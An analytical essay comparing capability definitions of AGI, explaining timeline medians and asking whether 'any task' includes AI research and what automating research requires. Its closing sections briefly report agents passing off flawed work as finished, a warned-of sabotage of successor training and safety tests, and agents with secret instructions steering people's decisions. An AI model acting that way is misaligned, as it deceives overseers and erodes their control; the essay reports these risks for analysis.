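# Capability definitions of AGI and what they imply for timelines

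## What capability definitions of AGI say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most or all of the thinking work that people do, unlike a program that only plays chess. Most current definitions are capability definitions, which specify what a system must be able to do, but not how it works, how many people use it or what effects it has on the world.

Such a definition raises three questions. If a system can do any task a person can do, can it also do the research that produces better AI, and will anybody use it for that? Does the definition itself give any reason to believe that such a system exists, or will exist by some date? When a forecaster names a year for AGI, is that the year somebody could build it, the year it first runs, or the year it does a noticeable share of the world's work? The answers can depend on single words in the definition,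 so it is a mistake to answer confidently without quoting the definition, as people often do.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. Gubrud's definition combined capability with mechanism, requiring AGI to do the jobs that need human intelligence and to rival the brain "in complexity and speed". Most later writers dropped the comparison with the brain. Some instead defined AGI by its effects. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, mentions $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output as thresholds of this kind. A system could meet every capability definition and still fall short of these thresholds if its owner didn't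 use it.

### Feasible, built, deployed, felt

A system that could do a tax accountant's work from end to end might pass through four states, none of which guarantees the next. It is feasible once somebody could build a working version with known methods, even if nobody does. It exists once somebody has built it. It is deployed once it prepares real returns, either inside the company that made it or for customers. Its use may later change the economy, as fees fall, firms hire fewer junior accountants and productivity figures change.

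*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between the existence of AGI ("capability existence"), its deployment ("operational deployment") and economic change ("societal transformation onset"). Language models drafted most of the report, while the researchers supplied outlines, checked facts and revised. The distinction is still useful because it explains how a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

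RAND's scheme has no separate place for feasibility. This matters because Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about feasibility in the largest survey in the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, implement the task in less than a year. A milestone defined this way can be reached even if no one has built a system that performs the task.

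RAND's scheme also has a gap between existence and deployment. It counts a capability as deployed only once it enters widely used products or workflows, so a developer using an unreleased model for its own research falls between the two stages. Automated AI research would presumably start this way, so it is better to count any use in real work as deployment, whether inside or outside the developer.

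### Six definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 charter probably contains the best-known definition. The main milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems from Level 1 to Level 5 in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They consider Level 2, Competent AGI, the best match for many earlier definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tests that psychologists give to people. METR's briefing states what METR means by AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and practised forecasters about AI every month, and the definition it gave them appears in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

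| Definition | Wording | State that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Built; arguably deployed |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers"; "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Feasible |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" on a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills" | Built, and shown to work |
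| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Built, and tested |
| METR | "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level"; this covers "complex, months-long projects" | Built |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | "commercially available"; can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation"; does so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks"; "inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" | Built and on sale |

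The right-hand column takes some interpretation. Morris and colleagues say explicitly that a demonstration is enough. They criticise OpenAI's charter on this point, because a system realises economic value only when somebody uses it, and law, ethics or custom may prevent that. Read literally, METR's word "automates" means that machines have already taken over the work. But METR writes in the same briefing that AGI's effect on jobs depends on how fast firms adopt it, which would make no sense if adoption were part of the definition.

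The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires the system to be "commercially available", which makes the date of AGI later than if the system only had to exist. If a laboratory had a system that beat professionals at everything but used it only for its own research, AGI would not have arrived under this definition. The question to the panel added a further condition by asking when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists.

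All of these wordings soon change when people paraphrase them. In a footnote to its own article, the Institute describes a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which omits the price limit and the 90th percentile. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but in their chapter on definitions as systems that carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human. The second wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but the report attaches it to results from Grace and colleagues, whose question was worded quite differently. OpenAI now says less about its own definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

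### Reading the clauses

The strictest word in the table is "every". Under HLMI, one task that does not yet meet the standard is enough to postpone the date, except for aspects of work where being human is an advantage (the survey's example is acceptance as a jury member). "Most" is looser and also vaguer, because its meaning depends on what is counted. If an economy consists of 100 tasks, and 70 of them are clerical tasks that together earn 30% of all wages, a system that does those 70 does most of the tasks but only 30% of the economically valuable work as measured by wages. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether to count tasks or their economic value.

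The Forecasting Research Institute's wording uses both kinds of word, with odd results. In an economy of 500 office occupations with ten equally important tasks each, a system that fails one task in every occupation, or 500 in total, still qualifies because it does 90% of each job. A system that fails only two tasks does not qualify if both belong to the same occupation, because it does only 80% of that job. This is backwards for anyone interested in full automation, because the system that qualifies leaves work for people in all 500 occupations, while the other leaves work in only one.

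Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI by performance on "most cognitive tasks". They write that the pass mark on a future test would be "a very high percentage", but decline to give a figure. Their scheme also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and prefer five grades. One of the grades in their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) is successful operation in the majority of human cognitive task domains. Counting domains differs from counting tasks, since a system may operate in law and still be unable to do half of what lawyers do.

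These differences matter mainly because AI systems are jagged, meaning they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The more jagged a system is, the longer the gap between when it can do most tasks and when it can do all of them.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether they include physical work. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues treat physical ability as a bonus, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind and not its "actuators or sensors". OpenAI's charter is ambiguous. It refers to economically valuable work, much of which is physical, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and infer that the company did not mean to include physical work. Definitions that exclude physical work also differ in how much they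 exclude. METR's covers all non-physical work, including an electrician's invoicing, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's covers only occupations that are primarily non-physical, and so excludes everything an electrician does.

A capability definition also has to specify which people the machine is compared with. A person at the 90th percentile of a group does better than 90% of its members, so the skill this implies depends on the group. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Portuguese at all, while the median professional translator of that pair is very good. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Their levels range from "somewhat better than an unskilled human" through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to better than everyone. For their newer set of tests, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google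 DeepMind, propose a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education, which is a much lower standard for specialised work.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult and explicitly exclude the pooled skills of all such adults, a distinction they describe as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A well-educated adult meets their definition more or less by construction. No single person could come near meeting the HLMI or METR definitions, because nobody is an expert accountant, radiologist, patent lawyer and game designer at once. Using the word "AGI" for all of these definitions obscures this difference, which is the largest in the table.

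The Forecasting Research Institute also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance. Without a fixed reference point, the standard would rise as professionals improve by using AI tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task.

Only two of the six definitions limit cost. If a piece of work costs an employer $200 in a person's time, the machine must do it for less than $200 to count toward HLMI. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it must do the work for no more than $1,000 in inference cost (the cost of running a model after training). Under the other four, a machine that needs $50,000 of computing for the same job would still count. A system that costs four times as much as a worker could therefore be AGI by the Institute's definition even though most employers would have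 no reason to buy it. HLMI excludes such a system, so it should arrive later than the ability to do the work at any cost.

Reliability gets less attention than it deserves. None of the six wordings contains an error rate, so "can do" might mean once, usually or always. Suppose two systems can do every step of a 20-step job, but one gets each step right 95% of the time and the other 99%. If errors are independent and never caught, the first finishes about 36% of its jobs without a mistake (0.95²⁰) and the second about 82%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, does include reliability in his definition, which Morris and colleagues quote with approval. They make a similar point in response to two researchers who had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs. They argue that a model that writes code on any subject but is not dependably correct has enough breadth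 but not enough performance.

#### Time, and learning

METR's phrase "months-long projects" makes the length of a task part of the definition. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) treats this idea most fully, replacing the single threshold with a scale. Ngo defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to finish. A one-second AGI must beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI must beat them at exams, short articles and most individual tasks in office jobs, and a one-day AGI at negotiating a business deal or reviewing a scientific paper. A one-month AGI must beat them at making new scientific discoveries and building large software applications, and a one-year AGI at "basically everything", since people can nearly always split longer projects into parts. The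 time limit applies only to the human experts. Burnell and colleagues argue that the machine's speed should be measured too, because an assistant that needs six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that needs a minute.

The scale is appealing because it allows intermediate answers to the question of how close we are to AGI. One commenter on Ngo's post raised a good objection, arguing that what a person does during a month of work matters as much as the length of time. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month and may be easy for a machine, whereas spending a month working out the principles of a new kind of laser sensor requires building concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo conceded that machines will not become able to do all tasks of the same length at once, and claimed only that these abilities will arrive closer together than one would otherwise expect. The definition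 does not depend on this empirical prediction.

Another reader objected that some tasks take people longer than a year, chiefly learning a profession. If a system could do every existing job but could not learn a new one, people would still have a place in the economy, because new jobs keep appearing. Definitions differ on whether AGI must be able to learn. Morris and colleagues make learning new skills a prerequisite, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. Hendrycks and colleagues make the storage of new long-term memories one of their ten components. Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should retain what it learns, while many current ones learn only in training or within a single session. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers the tasks that professionals perform, with 2025 as the standard, so a system might meet it using only what it had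 learnt beforehand. The "every task" in the definition of HLMI includes learning a trade if that is itself a task, but the survey does not address whether it is.

### One machine or many

The order of two small words can change a definition more than any of these clauses. Compare:

- For every task, there is some machine that can do it.
- There is some machine that can do every task.

If the second statement is true, so is the first, but the reverse does not hold. If the only tasks were playing chess, predicting protein shapes and correcting spelling, existing software could do them all. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than the world's best scientists, and Grammarly corrects spelling at what Morris and colleagues rate as expert level. But no single program could do two of these tasks, and nobody would call this software generally intelligent.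 *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) makes the same point with AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but is "not competent at anything else".

The definitions in the table differ on whether a single system must do everything. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "an AI" and the Forecasting Research Institute of "a commercially available AI system", so both require one. HLMI is defined in terms of "machines", so a large enough collection of specialized machines would satisfy it. Such a collection would also satisfy the same survey's definition of full automation of labor, which is met when "for any occupation, machines could be built". OpenAI's "systems" is ambiguous.

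The words "could be built" add another complication, because it may be feasible to build a machine for any one occupation by a given date but not for all of them. Suppose a laboratory could automate any one of 1,000 occupations within a year, but has the staff to work on only five at a time. Automating all of them would take 200 years. This problem doesn't arise with a single general system, because the same machine can do every occupation.

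Specialist systems can, to some extent, be wired together and treated as one machine. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including tools and built-in modules, and note that modern AI systems may call on other AI systems. But some part of the combined system has to recognise what kind of task has come in, divide it up and combine the results, and there is no specialist to call for a task that nobody foresaw. The clause about learning new skills therefore distinguishes a general system from a large collection of specialists.

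Phrases like "any human" cause similar trouble. Ngo predicted that AI would "beat any human" at writing plans across many domains, and he had to explain that he did not mean the best human in each domain. If a lawyer scores 95 in law and 40 in medicine, a doctor scores the reverse, and a machine scores 80 in both, the machine's average of 80 beats each person's 67.5, but the machine scores lower than the specialist in each field. Whether it has "outperformed humans" depends on which comparison the speaker means.

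### What a timeline is

Forecasters usually give an AGI timeline as a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone, rather than as a single date. For each year, the distribution gives the chance that the milestone will have happened by then. An imaginary forecaster might hold the following distribution.

| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2038 | 2045 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
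| Chance that it has happened | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The median is the date at which the chance reaches 50%, here 2045. It can differ from the most likely year, though the two are easily confused. In this example, the chance rises fastest between 2030 and 2035, by four percentage points a year, so the most likely single years come at least a decade before the median. The remaining 20% covers everything after 2100, including never. Forecasters rarely quote an average date because an average can't include "never".

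Because the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the event won't happen before 2100, we can also calculate a conditional median, which is the median date assuming that it does. This is the date by which the forecaster's probability reaches 40%, half of the remaining 80%, and here it is 2038. That is seven years earlier than the ordinary median, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same, so any chart that shows both should label them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports its AGI dates as conditional medians.

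Surveys have to combine many such distributions. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three year-probability pairs. Half of the respondents supplied years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half supplied probabilities for fixed years. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. The result is not the view of a typical respondent. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 20%, the average is 55%, so the combined median falls before 2040 even though the second person's own median is later. "The median expert" usually means the middle answer when the experts' answers are ranked.

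If every system that meets definition A must also meet definition B, then B cannot be met later than A, and B must be at least as probable as A by any given year. For example, Expert AGI, as Morris and colleagues define it, is also at least Competent AGI, so a forecaster who gives Expert AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and Competent AGI 30% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence. Likewise, AGI cannot exist before it is feasible. Many pairs of definitions are not related in this way. A system might outperform professionals on 90% of their tasks but fail the part of the Hendrycks test that involves remembering the gist of a film, while a machine with the mind of one well-educated adult could not do a tax lawyer's job. The wording of these two definitions alone therefore doesn't determine which would be met first.

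## Whether "able to do any task" includes AI research

People who expect AGI to speed up AI progress often rely on a short argument:

1. AGI can do every task that people can do.
2. AI research consists of tasks that people do.
3. Therefore, AGI can do AI research.

"AI research" here means what METR calls AI research and development, the work of finding and implementing ways to improve what AI systems can do. If "able to do any task" includes this work, a developer with an AGI could use it to build better AI.

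The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. Its validity is clearest if AI research as a whole counts as one large task, because an AGI that can do every task can then do that one. If research is only a collection of small tasks, being able to do each of them may not be enough, just as a pianist who can play every note in a sonata may still be unable to play the sonata. But researchers also plan the small tasks, check them and put the results together. These are tasks too, so an AGI that can do every task can do them as well.

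### Which definitions guarantee research ability

Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of AGI. For each of the six definitions already introduced, the table shows the most a system could lack and still qualify as AGI.

| Definition | Guarantees the ability to do AI research? | What a qualifying system could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, better and more cheaply than people | Only work in which being human is an advantage |
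| OpenAI, charter | No | All of AI research |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | No | All of AI research |
| METR | No | All of AI research, though it must manage other projects that last months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | In large part | A tenth of a researcher's useful non-physical tasks, and any physical ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | All of AI research |

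HLMI is the only definition that supports the argument as it stands. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, that includes an AI researcher's tasks. The researchers who answered the HLMI survey don't seem to have reasoned this way. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that they gave machines a lower chance of doing an AI researcher's job by 2033 than of reaching HLMI by about then.

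A definition that requires a system to do "most" work doesn't guarantee that the system can do AI research, because the whole field, if small enough, could fall within the work it can't do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI research makes up one-thousandth of all economically valuable work. A system that does 99.9% of all such work could still leave out the entire field. To guarantee even half of AI research, the definition would have to require 99.95%. The same reasoning applies to METR's "vast majority" and to the "most cognitive tasks" of Competent AGI.

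Sarma and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work, but they advise planners to watch AI research separately and to rethink any assumption of long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of it. This is sensible because a system could meet their definition without any AI research being substantially automated, and AI systems could pass the 50% threshold before any of them met the definition.

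None of this makes it likely that a system able to do most work would be bad at AI research, since it could presumably write software and analyse data, which make up much of the job. But which abilities tend to go together is an empirical question, and it is worth checking here because AI systems' abilities are uneven.

Competent AGI comes closer to including AI research than the other "most" definitions because it requires the ability to learn new skills. But it doesn't require the ability to learn every skill a person can learn, so a system could meet it without being able to learn AI research. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, focuses on learning and describes AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A system could match that breadth with different tasks, and most people's range doesn't include AI research.

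Even a definition that covers research may not require the system to be good at it. Competent AGI is measured against people who already have the skill in question, so the standard for AI research would be the median AI researcher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human" and at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It cites Competent AGI as the level it describes, so its standard for AI research would also be the median AI researcher, not the median adult, who cannot do AI research at all.

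The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation, which presumably includes AI researcher, but it requires only 90% of the tasks. If an AI researcher's job consists of 20 tasks, a system can fail two and still qualify, and those two might be deciding which experiments to run and working out whether a surprising result is real. How much such a system speeds up research depends on how long the remaining tasks take. If those two take up 30 days of a 100-day project, a system that does the other 18 instantly shortens the project to 30 days, rather than the 10 days that "90% of tasks" might suggest.

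Passing a battery of cognitive tests doesn't guarantee that a system can do AI research. The tests of Hendrycks and colleagues include recalling the gist of a film, picking out the wrong note in a piece of music and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system that passed them all would have the abilities of a very proficient well-educated adult, but most such adults don't know how to improve the training of a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that passing the tests would show this ability. They define "Recursive AI" separately, as AI that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so produce markedly more advanced AI without human input. They include it in a list of types of AI and write that some of these could arrive before or after AGI.

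Shorter lists of tests have the same gap. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI, which Morris and colleagues report: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The programming task is the closest to AI research, but someone else still decides what the program is for. 80,000 Hours similarly criticise the four-part definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus because it requires general robotic abilities but not long projects or new scientific insights. A model could therefore meet the definition without helping much to automate research, and an excellent automated researcher could fail it because it lacked the robotic abilities.

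### Whether research is a set of tasks

The second premise is harder to assess. For these definitions to be testable, a task must be a piece of work whose result somebody can judge. Much of AI research fits this description, including fixing a bug or training a model at three settings and reporting which works best, but other parts fit less well.

Researchers have to decide what to work on. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (2025) compares two assignments that both end in a research paper. In one, the system is given the topic and a fixed set of articles. In the other, it has to find the important articles and the gap between them by itself, as a lead researcher does. The paper proposes recording how much initiative each version of a task requires. Without such a record, "write a research paper" might appear on a list of things AI can do even though a person did the hardest part.

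*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks whose results can be verified from open-ended research problems. Its two case studies provide what it calls preliminary evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research autonomously. The paper also allows that open-ended skills may not be on the critical path to automating AI research. If they aren't, agents that only do verifiable tasks could matter a great deal without doing everything a researcher does.

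A closely related ability is what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Taste is hard to judge because the evidence arrives late and is incomplete. If two people propose different experiments and the laboratory can run only one, nobody finds out how the other would have gone. Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that today's systems learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data, as scientists sometimes must. They call this the abstraction barrier and leave open whether it is a real limit.

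Long projects are awkward for a different reason, because nobody can list their tasks in advance. Suppose a team plans to spend six months on a new training method. In week three it finds that the method's apparent success comes from a fault in the test, so it abandons the method and spends the next five months studying the fault. A system doing this work needs to remember what it has tried and why. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. They argued that the usual workaround, putting everything into the text a model can read at once, does not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

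Whether a definition covers physical work matters if "AI research" means everything that goes into improving AI, rather than one occupation. An AI researcher's job doesn't include making computer chips, so a machine could do it without that ability, but better AI also depends on more and better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten because each figure is uncertain. A system limited to non-physical work might take over the research behind the threefold gain in algorithms and could help design chips, but people would still have to build and run the factories. HLMI includes that factory work because it covers every task, while the non-physical definitions exclude it.

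Finally, some research tasks don't exist yet. Nobody in 2010 had the job of testing whether a chatbot could be talked into giving dangerous advice. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions based on lists of tasks because the list is open-ended. This is a particular problem for research, which keeps creating new tasks. An early definition of AGI that Burnell and colleagues quote addresses it by requiring systems to learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

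#### The reply, and what it costs

A defender of the argument can answer that all of these are also tasks. Choosing a problem is a task, as is revising a plan in week three. Running a chip factory is many tasks, and any new kind of work that appears next year will be a task too. I think this reply succeeds, in that it is hard to name anything an employer would pay a researcher to do that could not be called a task. The second premise then becomes true almost by definition.

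This makes the first premise harder to verify, because "every task" now includes work whose results take years to appear or depend heavily on luck. Suppose 10% of the projects chosen by ordinary researchers succeed, against 20% of those chosen by very good ones, and each project takes a year. A laboratory would need to run about 200 projects chosen by a machine with very good judgement and about 200 chosen by an ordinary researcher to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Few laboratories could afford to do that for a single task.

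People can easily use "task" in two senses without noticing. Suppose someone shows that a model passes every available test, concludes that it can do every task, and infers that it can do AI research. The tests cover short pieces of work with checkable results, but the inference requires "task" to include choosing problems and running long projects. Either sense is acceptable if used throughout, but switching between them makes the argument invalid.

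The argument also adds no new information about a particular system, because establishing that a system can do every task already requires establishing that it can do AI research. The reverse inference is more useful, because failing at one task is enough to show that a system can't do every task. If *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is right about the agents it tested, they did not meet an every-task definition, however well they did on other tasks.

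Psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that no single type of intelligence can do everything, and that different cognitive abilities can be in tension with each other. This is a problem for definitions that require one system to do every task. It matters less for HLMI, which allows different machines to do different tasks, or for AI research, which people with different strengths already divide among themselves.

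### What follows for dates

If a definition of AGI includes AI research, AGI cannot arrive before AI that can do AI research, because AI meets the definition only when it can do every task the definition covers. The following invented example has an economy of seven equally valuable tasks.

| Task | First year a machine can do it |
|---|---|
| Write and debug software | 2027 |
| Draft contracts | 2028 |
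| Keep accounts | 2029 |
| Run and analyse experiments | 2030 |
| Teach an online class | 2031 |
| Choose research problems | 2036 |
| Repair plumbing | 2045 |

Suppose AI research requires writing software, running experiments and choosing problems. Machines can then do AI research in 2036, when the last of these three tasks becomes possible. If AGI means every task, it arrives in 2045, nine years after AI that can do research. If it means every non-physical task, both arrive in 2036. If it means most tasks, four out of seven are enough, and AGI arrives in 2030, six years before machines can do AI research.

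If AGI means AI that can do every task, a forecast for AGI therefore also gives a latest date for AI that can do research. If it means AI that can do only "most tasks", AI that can do research could arrive before or after it, so using the forecast to predict when AI will start improving itself requires a further argument.

The dates in such a table also affect each other. Machines that can do research from 2036 might help develop better robots and bring the date for plumbing forward from 2045 to 2040. That would shorten the gap, but AGI still couldn't arrive before automated research, because research is among the tasks that AGI has to be able to do.

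The same ordering holds for probabilities and ordinary medians, but not for conditional medians. Suppose a forecaster gives both milestones a 20% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2040, but for 2100 gives AGI still 40% and research-capable AI 90%. The conditional median for AGI is 2035, when its probability reaches half of 40%. The conditional median for research-capable AI is after 2040, because its probability must reach 45%, half of 90%. Research-capable AI can't arrive after AGI, yet it has the later conditional median in this consistent set of forecasts.

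Several writers expect AI to contribute to research well before AGI. METR mention that systems short of AGI might substantially automate AI research and so bring AGI forward. Genewein and colleagues write that such systems may help researchers find alternatives if current methods prove insufficient for AGI. 80,000 Hours expect AI that meaningfully speeds up AI research to come before a fully automated researcher. Helping with research, or doing much of it, is easier than doing all of it, so these claims don't show that the whole job will be automated early.

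### PASTA: defining the milestone by research

Defining the milestone as research ability avoids the inference. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) with PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. The term covers any AI system or collection of systems that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed" to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to free the discussion from some of the "unnecessary baggage" of AGI, and argued that something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

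PASTA covers much more than AI research, including biology experiments and the design of manufacturing processes, but a PASTA system need not be able to teach a class or draft a contract unless research requires it. PASTA therefore cannot arrive before AI that can do AI research, or after AI that can do every task. Recursive AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, is narrower than PASTA because it concerns only AI, but stricter because it allows no human input.

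Karnofsky imagined developers building PASTA by training separate systems for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising designs, then training "manager" systems to divide up the work and others to act as judges. One of his suggestions bears on the problem of taste. Developers could train one judge to assess a paper's originality from how later papers cite it, then use its verdicts to train a second judge that sees only the paper and earlier literature. The second judge could assess a new paper without waiting years for citations. This would make research easier to score, but a system trained on those scores might learn to write papers that attract citations, which isn't quite the same as making discoveries.

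The definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. If machines gradually took over every research activity while progress continued at its present pace, it would be unclear whether PASTA had arrived. "Essentially" is also vague, and a lot depends on it. Two months later, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific progress needs. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval. The remaining 1% could then hold up everything else. He added that the researchers who forecast HLMI might have had in mind something slightly weaker than "every task" literally means, and that this small difference could greatly change the effects.

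Karnofsky largely accepted the objection, agreeing that his conclusions require extreme automation, with at most a small set of tasks left to people. But he argued that the automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because these would supply the energy and materials to build more of the same. This covers far less than "every task", but most of the work is physical, and he acknowledged that he had not shown how machines would do each activity without waiting for people or experimental results.

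## From being able to do research to automating it

An AI system that can do AI research may never be used for it. A developer will hand over its research only if the system costs less than people for work of the same quality, there is enough computing power for both the system and its experiments, people can trust the results, and the developer allows it. Even then, progress may not speed up much, because some steps in research will take as long as before even if AI does the rest.

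### Price, computing power, trust and permission

Of the definitions discussed so far, only HLMI requires a machine to cost less than a person. Laboratories care about the price of a usable result, which can be much higher than the price of an attempt. Suppose a researcher who costs $200 an hour needs six hours for a task, which comes to $1,200. An attempt by an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps and can write and run code) costs $100, and the researcher spends an hour checking it, so each attempt costs $300. If 35% of attempts succeed and the failures are worthless, a usable result costs about $860. If checking takes two hours, a usable result costs about $1,430, which is more than the researcher would cost working alone.

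*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how its own researchers use agents, estimates that in October agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000. OpenAI spends this in addition to its researchers' salaries, so price isn't stopping it from using agents as assistants, but the spending doesn't show that agents could replace the researchers at that price.

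Agents and experiments both need computing power, so if a laboratory with a fixed supply runs more agents, it has less left for experiments. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would accept far fewer experiments to keep the agents.

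Checking takes so long partly because agents present flawed work as finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Other agents could do the checking, but they may miss the same mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an agent with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage the training of its successor, or the tests meant to reveal such goals.

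Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between handing over to AI the execution of research, the review of it and the decisions about it. They say companies have handed over most of the execution and much of the review, but people still set the broad directions and approve large training runs and releases. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to develop better AI, which then contributes to further improvements.

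A company can also hand over decisions without meaning to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Someone who approves an agent's proposals in this way may not be making the decision, even though they have the authority to make it.

### Why automated research need not mean faster progress

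Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing the remaining steps to AI, because the steps left to people slow down the whole process. They base this on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole gets done 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes nine days and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 19 days and runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it can never run more than ten times faster.

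| Share of the original time that AI takes over | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it does matters more than any further speed. If AI did its share instantly, raising that share from 80% to 90% would double the overall speed of research, from five times the original to ten, while raising it from 10% to 20% would increase the speed only from 1.1 times to 1.25. This supports the prediction that companies will want to hand the last steps to AI. But research can speed up a good deal long before AI does all of it, since automating half the work is enough to nearly double the pace. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

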